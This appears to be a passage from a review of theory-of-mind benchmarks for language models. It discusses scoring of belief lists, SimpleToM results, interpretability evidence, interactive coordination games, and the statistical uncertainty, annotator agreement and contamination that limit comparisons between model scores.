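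Qwen3 32B labelled 15 points more accurately than Qwen3 8B, but much of that difference may come from formatting. About 14% of the smaller model's labelling output was unusable. If all of it was scored as wrong, the smaller model was about 75% accurate on the rest, only four points below the larger model.

Every model scored 9 to 44 points higher on facts than on characters' direct beliefs. The researchers conclude that models can follow what happens in a story but have difficulty working out which character knows what.

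The length of the lists may explain some of this difference. The reference lists average 25 entries per story, about 8 facts and 17 beliefs, while Mistral Large's lists average only 10. Ten entries that each matched a different reference entry would give a precision of 100% but a recall of only 40%, for an F1 of 57%. Only 14% of Mistral Large's entries matched nothing, so its F1 is low mainly because it left entries out. Some omissions may be beliefs too obvious to list, such as a character knowing what she has just done. In contrast, 64% of Llama 3.1 8B's entries matched nothing in the reference lists.

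The ranking by lists also differs from the ranking by multiple-choice questions, mostly because Gemma 3 27B wrote the second-best lists overall but had the lowest multiple-choice score. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.40 across the nine models and 0.81 without Gemma. Gemma's multiple-choice score is suspiciously low, because it got only 60% on false-belief questions but wrote the best lists of any model for the same stories. It may be better at listing beliefs than at choosing between options, but a problem with how it returned its answers could also explain the score.

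Individual cases are clearer evidence that a model can answer correctly despite a mistake about what a character knows. The researchers found models that answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was absent. They did not measure how often this happens.

### Why knowledge access is the weak point

One of the seven labels, knowledge access, describes who has a piece of information. A belief is private if the character hasn't shared it, shared if some of the characters know it together, and public if all of them do. Models labelled 56% to 75% of beliefs correctly, while always choosing the most common option would get 50%. All three proprietary models were less accurate on this label than on any of the other six.

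| Model | Private | Public | Shared | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 79.2 | 51.6 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67.3 | 71.9 | 47.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6 | 73.7 | 52.6 | 67.4 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 89.8 | 72.6 | 14.6 | 74.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 91.1 | 72.3 | 9.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.4 | 72.8 | 7.7 | 73.9 |

Mistral Small had the highest overall score but recognised only a tenth of the shared beliefs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised more than three-quarters despite a lower overall score. Shared beliefs make up less than 6% of the entries, so missing them lowers a model's overall score only slightly. But they matter a great deal for theory of mind, because a false-belief story often depends on some characters knowing something that another has missed.

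Some of the errors probably come from the labelling rules. A belief counts as private if the character hasn't shared it, even when everyone saw the event it concerns, and a model could easily interpret "private" differently. Three human annotators all agreed on the knowledge-access label for 86% of entries, the lowest rate for any of the seven labels.

Instructions with worked examples seem to help a lot. The models received no examples in the main test, but the researchers had earlier tried several of them with examples on 21 other stories. Gemma 3 27B got 93% of all labels right in that earlier test, compared with 78.5% in the main one. With the same kind of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's knowledge-access labels 89% of the time, slightly more often than it matched their labels for whether a belief was true. The two tests used different stories and reference labels, so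 the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that models have less trouble with knowledge access than the main test indicates.

### One model's references and another's judgement

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and labels for all 895 stories, and GPT-5 decided which entries in a model's list matched them. The researchers therefore left GPT-5 out of the first stage, and they tested no Claude model in the main comparison. Google's Gemini models are the only proprietary models whose lists were scored, so these scores can't be used to compare OpenAI's or Anthropic's models with open-weight ones.

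The choice of reference also affects the ranking. When the researchers replaced Claude's lists with Mistral Large's and left out the Mistral models, the seven remaining models each gained 1.6 to 7.1 points. Gemma 3 27B moved ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen3 32B moved ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the proprietary models lost their lead.

On the 21 stories for which people wrote the reference lists, Claude had an F1 of 72.9% and Mistral Large 70.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was last of seven models with 64.4%, although it came first in the main test. With so few stories, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign of a general advantage for proprietary models. Claude's score also means that the reference lists it wrote probably differ quite a lot from what people would write.

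The choice of judge matters even more for the size of the scores. Using Llama 3.3 70B instead of GPT-5 raised F1 by 14 to 19 points, though Llama agreed with people's decisions less often. GPT-5 also gave somewhat higher scores than people did, averaging 64.5% against their 58.2% on the same sample of lists. The best score of 61.63% is therefore useful for comparing models in the same test, but it doesn't mean that the model recovered about 60% of what the characters believe.

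### Knowing what someone knows and predicting what they do

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use what they can tell about a character's knowledge. The version for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference covers 21 models and 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

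- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (no)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (pay)
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (yes)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer that Mary can't see inside the can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three annotators judged valid in every respect. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for 12 of the models, where random guessing would score 50%.

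| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o3-mini | 85.4 | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
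| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Most of these models nearly always recognised that the character was unaware of the problem, but many then predicted that she would act as if she knew about it. They did even worse at judging her behaviour. Llama 3.1 405B called the character's action reasonable in only 10% of the stories.

The models' ranking doesn't follow their size, their release date or whether their weights are open. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-5 on both behaviour and judgement, and o1-preview did better than o1, the full version that followed it. Llama 3.1 405B did better than Llama 3.1 8B on awareness and behaviour but 45 points worse on judgement. The smaller model's 54.6% on judgement is close to guessing, while the larger one consistently gave the wrong answer.

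The character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100% on awareness. Like a test with only false beliefs, this one can't show whether a model distinguishes people who know something from people who don't. Adding stories in which Mary can see the mould would test whether it does.

The low judgement scores may partly come from how models interpret the word "reasonable". Paying for mouldy chips turns out badly, so a model that judges by the outcome would answer "no" even if it understood what Mary knew. But this can't explain the errors in predicting behaviour. Gu and colleagues also report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than models do.

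Gu and colleagues then gave three of the models a reminder, repeating the awareness question and the model's own answer before asking about behaviour. This raised GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5% to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%, so the models could evidently use the information when the prompt included it. The same reminder raised Claude's judgement score from 24.9% to 84.1%, but Llama 3.1 405B's only from 10.0% to 25.8%.

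Step-by-step prompting helped less, raising GPT-4o's behaviour score to 62.8% and leaving Llama 3.1 405B's about the same. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's written reasoning started from the snake and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, but did not explain how the neighbour could know about the snake. GPT-4o's better answers on ToMBench's pretend-play questions also came from a prompt that made it account for what the character knew.

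### The dispute over what scores show

Sceptics argue that such failures reveal a broader problem. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) defines theory of mind as a coherent, abstract and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, which need not resemble the human one. For example, if a language model expects people who want tea to open the left cupboard, it should also infer that someone who opens that cupboard may want tea.

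GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of people's actions were also often inconsistent with the mental states it inferred from such actions. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its social skill doesn't come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind. Inconsistency is stronger evidence for this than a low score would be, because a model can be consistent even if its answers differ from people's. But the result is for one model from 2024, and newer models may be more consistent.

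Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a different objection. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others' behaviour. A model might correctly predict that an opponent will play rock every time but still not play paper. Riemer and colleagues found that many open models predicted behaviour well but adapted poorly, even to partners with very simple strategies.

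Some researchers argue that most theory-of-mind tests for models are "broken" because they measure only prediction. The tests come from research on people, and a model may not use its predictions the way a person would. Chen and colleagues partly agree, writing that ToMBench measures understanding, which doesn't necessarily carry over to how a model behaves with people.

One reply to the sceptics uses evidence from inside the networks. If a model passed each kind of test with a separate trick, damaging the parts it uses for one kind should do little harm to the others. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this when they switched off units that respond differently to stories about minds and to control stories. In one story about a mind, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a control story, a printed bus schedule goes out of date. Both stories involve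 outdated information, but only the first involves a false belief.

Switching off these units lowered accuracy both on theory-of-mind questions and on questions about what speakers mean, such as those about irony. Across all 48 models in the wider study, accuracy on the two kinds of question was correlated (r = 0.68). A model's theory-of-mind score predicted its score on speakers' meaning better than its general language scores did. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" that models use the same mechanisms for both.

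However, the effect was small. Switching off the selected units produced an estimated drop of 0.25 on theory-of-mind questions, only 0.06 more than switching off the same number of units that had responded least to the difference between the stories. If these estimates are in log-odds, a model that got 50% right would fall to about 44% without the selected units and to about 45% without the least responsive ones. Only three of the eight ways of selecting units produced a clear extra effect on both kinds of question.

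Switching off the selected units also reduced accuracy on tests of entity tracking, which ask where objects are after several changes. The shared mechanism may keep track of people and things in general, without representing what anyone believes. Such a mechanism would help with stories about moved objects, but it wouldn't show that the model has a theory of mind.

The evidence from inside the networks weakens the claim that models use an unrelated trick for every test. It doesn't refute Muchovej and colleagues' argument, because a model could reuse the same units for many questions and still answer inconsistently. The same experiment couldn't settle the question for GPT-4o either, because OpenAI doesn't make the model's internal units available.

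### Do the rankings carry over to interactive tests?

Interactive tests check whether a model can act on what it works out about others. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of the same model play a word game without communicating. One copy might play a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win only if they choose the same one. The best choice depends on what the players know:

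- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "stitches", which fits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, both should choose "scalpel", since the surgeon has no reason to think of a tailor.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "bicycle", which fits neither.

Each of the 14 models played 90 games, based on ten pairs of professions. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. In the third, even Gemini struggled unless prompted to think about what the other player knew.

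When one player knew more, the other models mostly reached the expected word in only 20% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both choose it in about 6% of games, so these models did better than guessing. They usually failed because the better-informed player chose a word that fitted her own profession, or both professions, instead of one that fitted only her partner's. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models failed almost every time without the extra prompt, usually because at least one player chose the word for her own profession.

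The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the errors in the models' written reasoning. Many errors came from a model misstating or ignoring what the other player knew. In other games, both players described each other's knowledge correctly but still chose different words. This supports Riemer and colleagues' distinction between predicting others and adapting to them.

The game provides less evidence about model families, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only large proprietary model and most of the others had between 1 and 31 billion parameters. Gemini also wrote the ten scenarios, which may have favoured its own associations between words and professions. Playing against a copy of itself makes the game easier for a model with consistent habits, because both copies are likely to share them. The researchers haven't yet tested people, so it is unclear how often two people would agree on "bicycle".

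*EnactToM* also shows large differences between strong models, with Gemini Pro doing far better than GPT-5.4 at cooperative tasks. But neither test's models were also run on a broad theory-of-mind battery, so the results can't show whether a model's rank on a battery predicts its rank in interaction.

Iseno and colleagues compared seven models' accuracy on theory-of-mind tests with their scores in dialogue games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without saying it and the other guesses. The average game score correlated more strongly with accuracy on FANToM (0.85), which uses conversations, than with accuracy on ToMBench (0.66) or HiToM (0.45). The researchers suggest that questions about conversations better measure the skills a model needs in dialogue.

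Seven models are too few to support that conclusion. The approximate 95% range is 0.27 to 0.98 for the FANToM correlation and −0.18 to 0.94 for the ToMBench correlation. The ranges mostly overlap, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Scores on ToMBench's first-order belief questions had a correlation of 0.78 with the game scores, but scores on its second-order questions had almost none (−0.02). For HiToM, the correlation was 0.80 for first-order questions and between −0.20 and −0.05 for deeper ones. Iseno and colleagues suggest that cooperative games mostly require a model to know the facts and what its partner believes, so skill at reasoning about deeply nested beliefs makes little difference.

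Models' scores on HiToM's questions about where an object really is, which involve no beliefs, had a correlation of 0.84 with their game scores. The correlation for first-order beliefs was no higher, so the models that did well in the games may simply have been better at following a text.

*InMind* (2025) uses recordings of people playing 30 complete games of Avalon, in which players have secret roles and must work out who is on which side. The recordings include players' notes on their strategy during the game and their reflections afterwards. The models had trouble adapting their strategy, following how the reasoning developed over the game and matching the style of individual players.

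## How far can differences between scores be trusted?

If two models are given the same full set of tests in the same study, a ten-point difference between their overall scores is too large to be luck. A difference of one or two points is often luck, as is a 20-point difference on an ability tested with only 20 or 30 questions. Differences can also mislead because some answer keys are disputable, GPT-5.1 wrote most of the CogToM questions it later answered, and ToMBench may have been in newer models' training data.

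### Small sets of questions

The questions in a battery are a sample of all the similar questions its makers could have written, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this sampling error could be. If researchers kept repeating the test with new questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true accuracy.

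GPT-4-1106 got 8 of ToMBench's 30 pretend-play questions right, or 26.7%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the uncertainty in a percentage, runs from 14% to 44%. The model's true accuracy on such questions could therefore be well below or well above the 25% expected from guessing. The same score on all 2,860 ToMBench questions would give an interval of only 25.1% to 28.3%.

ToMBench tests many of its 31 abilities with few questions. Nineteen abilities have 42 questions or fewer. Six of these have only 20, so one answer changes the score by five percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest sets may not test an ability adequately.

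The usual formula for the margin on either side of a score is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula makes intervals too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model's accuracy were certain to be 100%. GPT-4-1106 answered all 20 questions on multiple desires correctly, but the Wilson interval for its accuracy, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend using instead, is 84% to 100%.

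A large battery doesn't solve this problem if its overall score gives small sets a lot of weight. The table shows approximate margins for GPT-4-1106's English scores, calculated for each ability with the usual formula and then combined the way ToMBench combines the scores.

| Category | Questions | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 290 | 52.1 | ±7.2 |
| Desires | 180 | 69.7 | ±6.8 |
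| Intentions | 340 | 84.7 | ±6.5 |
| Emotions | 420 | 75.7 | ±4.6 |
| Non-literal communication | 748 | 84.0 | ±4.2 |
| Beliefs | 882 | 82.8 | ±2.8 |
| Overall | 2,860 | 74.8 | ±2.3 |

If every question counted equally, the overall margin would be about 1.6 points. Intentions has more questions than Knowledge or Desires but a similar margin, because half of its score comes from two sets of 20 questions.

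### Questions that share a story

These margins assume that each answer is independent, but a model that misreads who left the room in a story will probably get several questions about that story wrong. ToMBench's 2,860 questions come from about 1,180 stories, and its 560 faux pas questions come from 140.

GPT-4-1106 scored 75.0% on faux pas, with a margin of error of 3.6 points if all 560 answers are independent. If answers about the same story are related, the margin could be wider, but only up to about 4.9 points, because the model got all four questions right for just 34.3% of the stories. If it had always got a story's four questions all right or all wrong, there would be only 140 independent results and the margin would be 7.2 points.

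Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same effect in Anthropic's models on other tests. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the margin of error 3.05 times as wide on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, but 1.1 times as wide on RACE-H, which has about three. ToMBench averages 2.4 questions per story, so margins that don't account for shared stories are probably only a little too narrow.

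Translations overlap in the same way. MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and allowing for the overlap made its margin of error 1.88 times as wide. Asking CogToM's 8,513 questions in both Chinese and English therefore provides much less information than asking 17,026 different questions would.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so Miller recommends comparing their answers question by question. Suppose two models each score about 80% on 2,860 questions. The margin of error on the difference is 2.1 points if their results are uncorrelated and 1.5 points if the correlation is 0.5, so a two-point gap would be statistically significant only in the second case.

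Readers usually can't do this calculation themselves, because it requires each model's answer to every question. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance.

Comparing models on many abilities also produces some significant differences by chance. Two models that were equally good at everything would still differ significantly at the 5% level on one or two of ToMBench's 31 abilities, on average (31 × 0.05 = 1.55). A single surprising result among the 31 is therefore weak evidence of a particular strength or weakness.

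### What does "human level" mean?

ToMBench's human scores come from 20 graduate students. If they split the questions equally, each answered 143. Chen and colleagues paid each student $15 and gave them no examples or training.

The students' scores have sampling error too. Their 65% on knowledge and attention is 13 right answers out of 20, with an interval of 43% to 82%. On nine of the 31 abilities, at least one GPT-4 version outscored the students. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to easy questions that resemble common training data and partly to the small question sets.

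The students scored between 65% and 76% on seven abilities, including mixed emotions, emotion regulation and the completion of failed actions. The question writers reported 100% agreement on the answers for six of the seven. But they measured agreement after discussing and revising the questions, so it doesn't show that a new reader would choose the same answers.

Some of the printed questions seem disputable. In one, Xiaohua is cooking dinner when a friend invites him to a film. His sister offers to take over, and he looks at the half-cooked food and hesitates. The model must say what he does next, and the options include continuing to cook and going to the film, either of which would be a natural ending.

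In another story, Nana's mother rewards her by letting her stay up late, but says not to tell her little brother. The question is how Nana appears on the surface. GPT-4-0613 answered "happy", which Chen and colleagues count as a mistake. They presumably expected "calm", because she has to hide the reward from her brother. But the question doesn't specify that he is in the room.

On questions like these, a model could beat the students by guessing better what the writers had in mind, without understanding people any better. The comparison is more informative where the students nearly always agreed with the answer key. For example, they got 94% on atypical emotional reactions, so GPT-4's 55% in English is good evidence of a real weakness. Having several people answer each question would help identify bad questions, because if most people chose the same "wrong" option, the key would probably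 be at fault.

### GPT-5.1 as author and test-taker

Tong and colleagues report how often CogToM's two annotators agreed with each other and with GPT-5.1's proposed answers. The table shows some of these results. An expert reviewed the questions that were disputed or flagged, and a draft counts as faulty if the expert found a real problem with the question or GPT-5.1's answer.

| Task | Category | Annotators agreed | Both agreed with GPT-5.1 | Faulty drafts |
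|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synesthetic Fallacy | Knowledge | 70.6% | 64.5% | 27.6% |
| Misattribution | Beliefs | 73.3% | 71.4% | 23.8% |
| Humor Task | Non-literal communication | 82.5% | 82.5% | 20.0% |
| Persuasion Story Task | Desires | 100% | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| Action Prediction | Intentions | 76.6% | 74.8% | 14.4% |
| Second-order false belief | Beliefs | 71.7% | 70.0% | 10.8% |
| Die with pictures | Percepts | 93.6% | 89.7% | 9.3% |
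| Yummy-yucky Task | Desires | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The drafts had different kinds of faults. In the persuasion stories, the share of faulty drafts equals the share on which GPT-5.1's answer matched neither annotator, so the problem was evidently GPT-5.1's answers. In the humour task, the share of faulty drafts equals the share of questions an annotator had flagged as having a problem (20%), which suggests that the questions themselves were at fault.

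The experts revised or discarded the faulty drafts, so the finished battery should be better than these figures suggest. But Tong and colleagues don't report agreement on the revised questions, so it is unclear how many problems remain. A model's errors need more scrutiny on a task where a quarter of the drafts were faulty than on the Yummy-yucky Task.

Tong and colleagues also plot the annotators' agreement against the models' average accuracy and take similar percentages as a sign that models perform like people, but agreement and accuracy are different measures. If two people each choose the intended answer 83% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong option at random, they agree on only about 70% of questions. The 70.6% agreement on Synesthetic Fallacy could therefore mean that each annotator was about 83% accurate, far above the models' average of about 50%. Tong and colleagues also claim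 100% human agreement on percept tasks, but they report 93.6% for the die questions and no figure for the other percept task.

GPT-5.1 probably benefited from the removal of questions it had got wrong, and it may also have written situations that are easy for it to interpret. The advantage was evidently limited, since GPT-5.1 got only 62% on the See-Know Task. Scoring every model separately on the examples experts wrote by hand would show whether GPT-5.1 does relatively better on its own questions.

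ToMBench has a milder version of this problem, because GPT-4-0613 translated the questions into English and was then tested on them. The model scored 7.4 points lower in English than in Chinese, so there is no sign that translating them helped. *OmniToM* raises a similar concern because its reference labels came from a language model.

### Questions that are easier than they look

A question can have a correct answer key and still not test what its label suggests. You et al. give the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the last move together, the answer is where the cake is now.

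One analysis counted the separate events that determine the layers of belief in HiToM's questions. Of the 120 questions with four layers, only three depend on four different events, and 89 depend on one or two. In 85% of the questions, the right answer is also either the object's real location or the answer to a question with fewer layers. A high score on the four-layer questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can track four layers of belief.

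Other tests contain plain mistakes. Chung and colleagues removed 50 questions from BigToM, a benchmark of true- and false-belief stories, because the stories left out an event that the answer depended on.

### Have models seen the questions?

ToMBench has been public since 2024. The ten models in its original study date from 2023, so they couldn't have trained on the published questions, but most later models could have. If they did, progress between generations may look larger than it is. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists about 40 theory-of-mind benchmarks, most of them with public code or data, so the problem is widespread.

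According to *XToM* (2025), a multilingual theory-of-mind test, models have probably trained on benchmarks released before their training began. One way to check is to ask a model for an example question and answer from a named benchmark. *MuSeToM* (2026) used this check and a second one on stories from BigToM and OpenToM, with 100 trials for each combination of model, dataset and check. It found no sign of direct contamination but says this doesn't rule contamination out. A model may also have learned from a question it can't recite, so it is useful to test models on altered stories as well.

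Recent models probably haven't memorised the whole ToMBench answer key. A model that had would score close to 100%, while o3 got 81.8% in Gong and colleagues' study and GPT-5.6 Luna got 73.8% on Chung and colleagues' subset. Limited exposure to the answers could still add a few points, and many recent models are only a few points apart.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a related problem, "training away". A developer may train an existing model on the questions it failed, and the model may then seem to have improved at theory of mind in general. The paper recommends testing openly accessible models, because researchers can keep a fixed copy and run it again. Users of a proprietary service can't easily check whether the model behind a name has changed.

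### Chinese and English

The ten original models' average ToMBench scores in Chinese and English are less than a point apart because larger differences in opposite directions mostly cancel out. A single model's scores in the two languages typically differ by 3.9 points, more than the sampling margin on GPT-4-1106's overall score.

The translation may explain some of this. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to use only the present tense, which made some of the wording odd. In the story about the boy who forgot his grandmother's flowers, she asks, "Do you water my flowers?", which sounds like a question about his habits. Such wording doesn't always make the task harder, since GPT-4-1106 did much better in English than in Chinese on honest mistakes like the boy's.

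Tong and colleagues translated CogToM with Baidu's translation service and checked the output by hand. Most models do about equally well on it in Chinese and English, though newer ones tend to be slightly better in Chinese and the Llama 2 and Mistral models are slightly better in English. A bilingual average is therefore reasonable for comparing recent models on CogToM, but ToMBench comparisons are safer when one model leads in both languages.

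### Scores from different papers

Two papers can correctly report different scores for the same model if they average the results differently. On ToMBench, GPT-4-1106 scores 74.8% in English when each category counts equally, but about 77% when each question does. Gong and colleagues count each question equally, so their 79.7% for GPT-4o should be compared with the 77%, which makes the gap between the models about three points rather than five.

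The choice of questions can reverse the ranking of two models. Many benchmarks include control questions, which test whether a model has followed the story rather than whether it understands the characters' mental states. Across the nine tests that Chung and colleagues used, Jev scores higher than GPT-3.5 when control questions are included (73.2% to 71.6%) but lower when they are excluded (69.1% to 70.9%).

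Scores also depend on how a test is run and marked. Tong and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, because this can change the model's behaviour and sometimes its average score. Chung and colleagues count an unreadable answer as wrong, so a model that understands the story but doesn't use the required format loses points.

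### A rule of thumb

If two models in the same table were equally good, chance would produce a gap of more than 140/√n percentage points between their scores at most about one time in 20, where n is the number of questions. That threshold is 31 points for 20 questions, 26 for 30, 10 for 200 and just under 3 for 2,860.

The rule is too strict when both scores are far from 50% or the models tend to miss the same questions, and too lenient when many questions share a story. ToMBench's overall score gives small sets extra weight, so three or four points is a safer minimum gap there.

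GPT-4's 20-point lead over Qwen-14B in English is easily large enough to trust, but Mistral-7B's half-point lead over Mixtral is not. GPT-5.6 Luna's 3.8-point lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash is too small to trust on the 730 ToMBench questions, where the threshold is 5.2 points, but large enough on the 2,154 CogToM questions, where the threshold is 3.0.

The rule doesn't work for scores from different papers. A better first check is to compare the scores of a model that both papers tested. If its score changed by ten points for no clear reason, a ten-point gap between two other models means little. GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 scored about 14 points higher in Chung and colleagues' study than its original ToMBench results would predict, so even fairly large gaps between scores from those two papers are poor evidence that one model is better than another.
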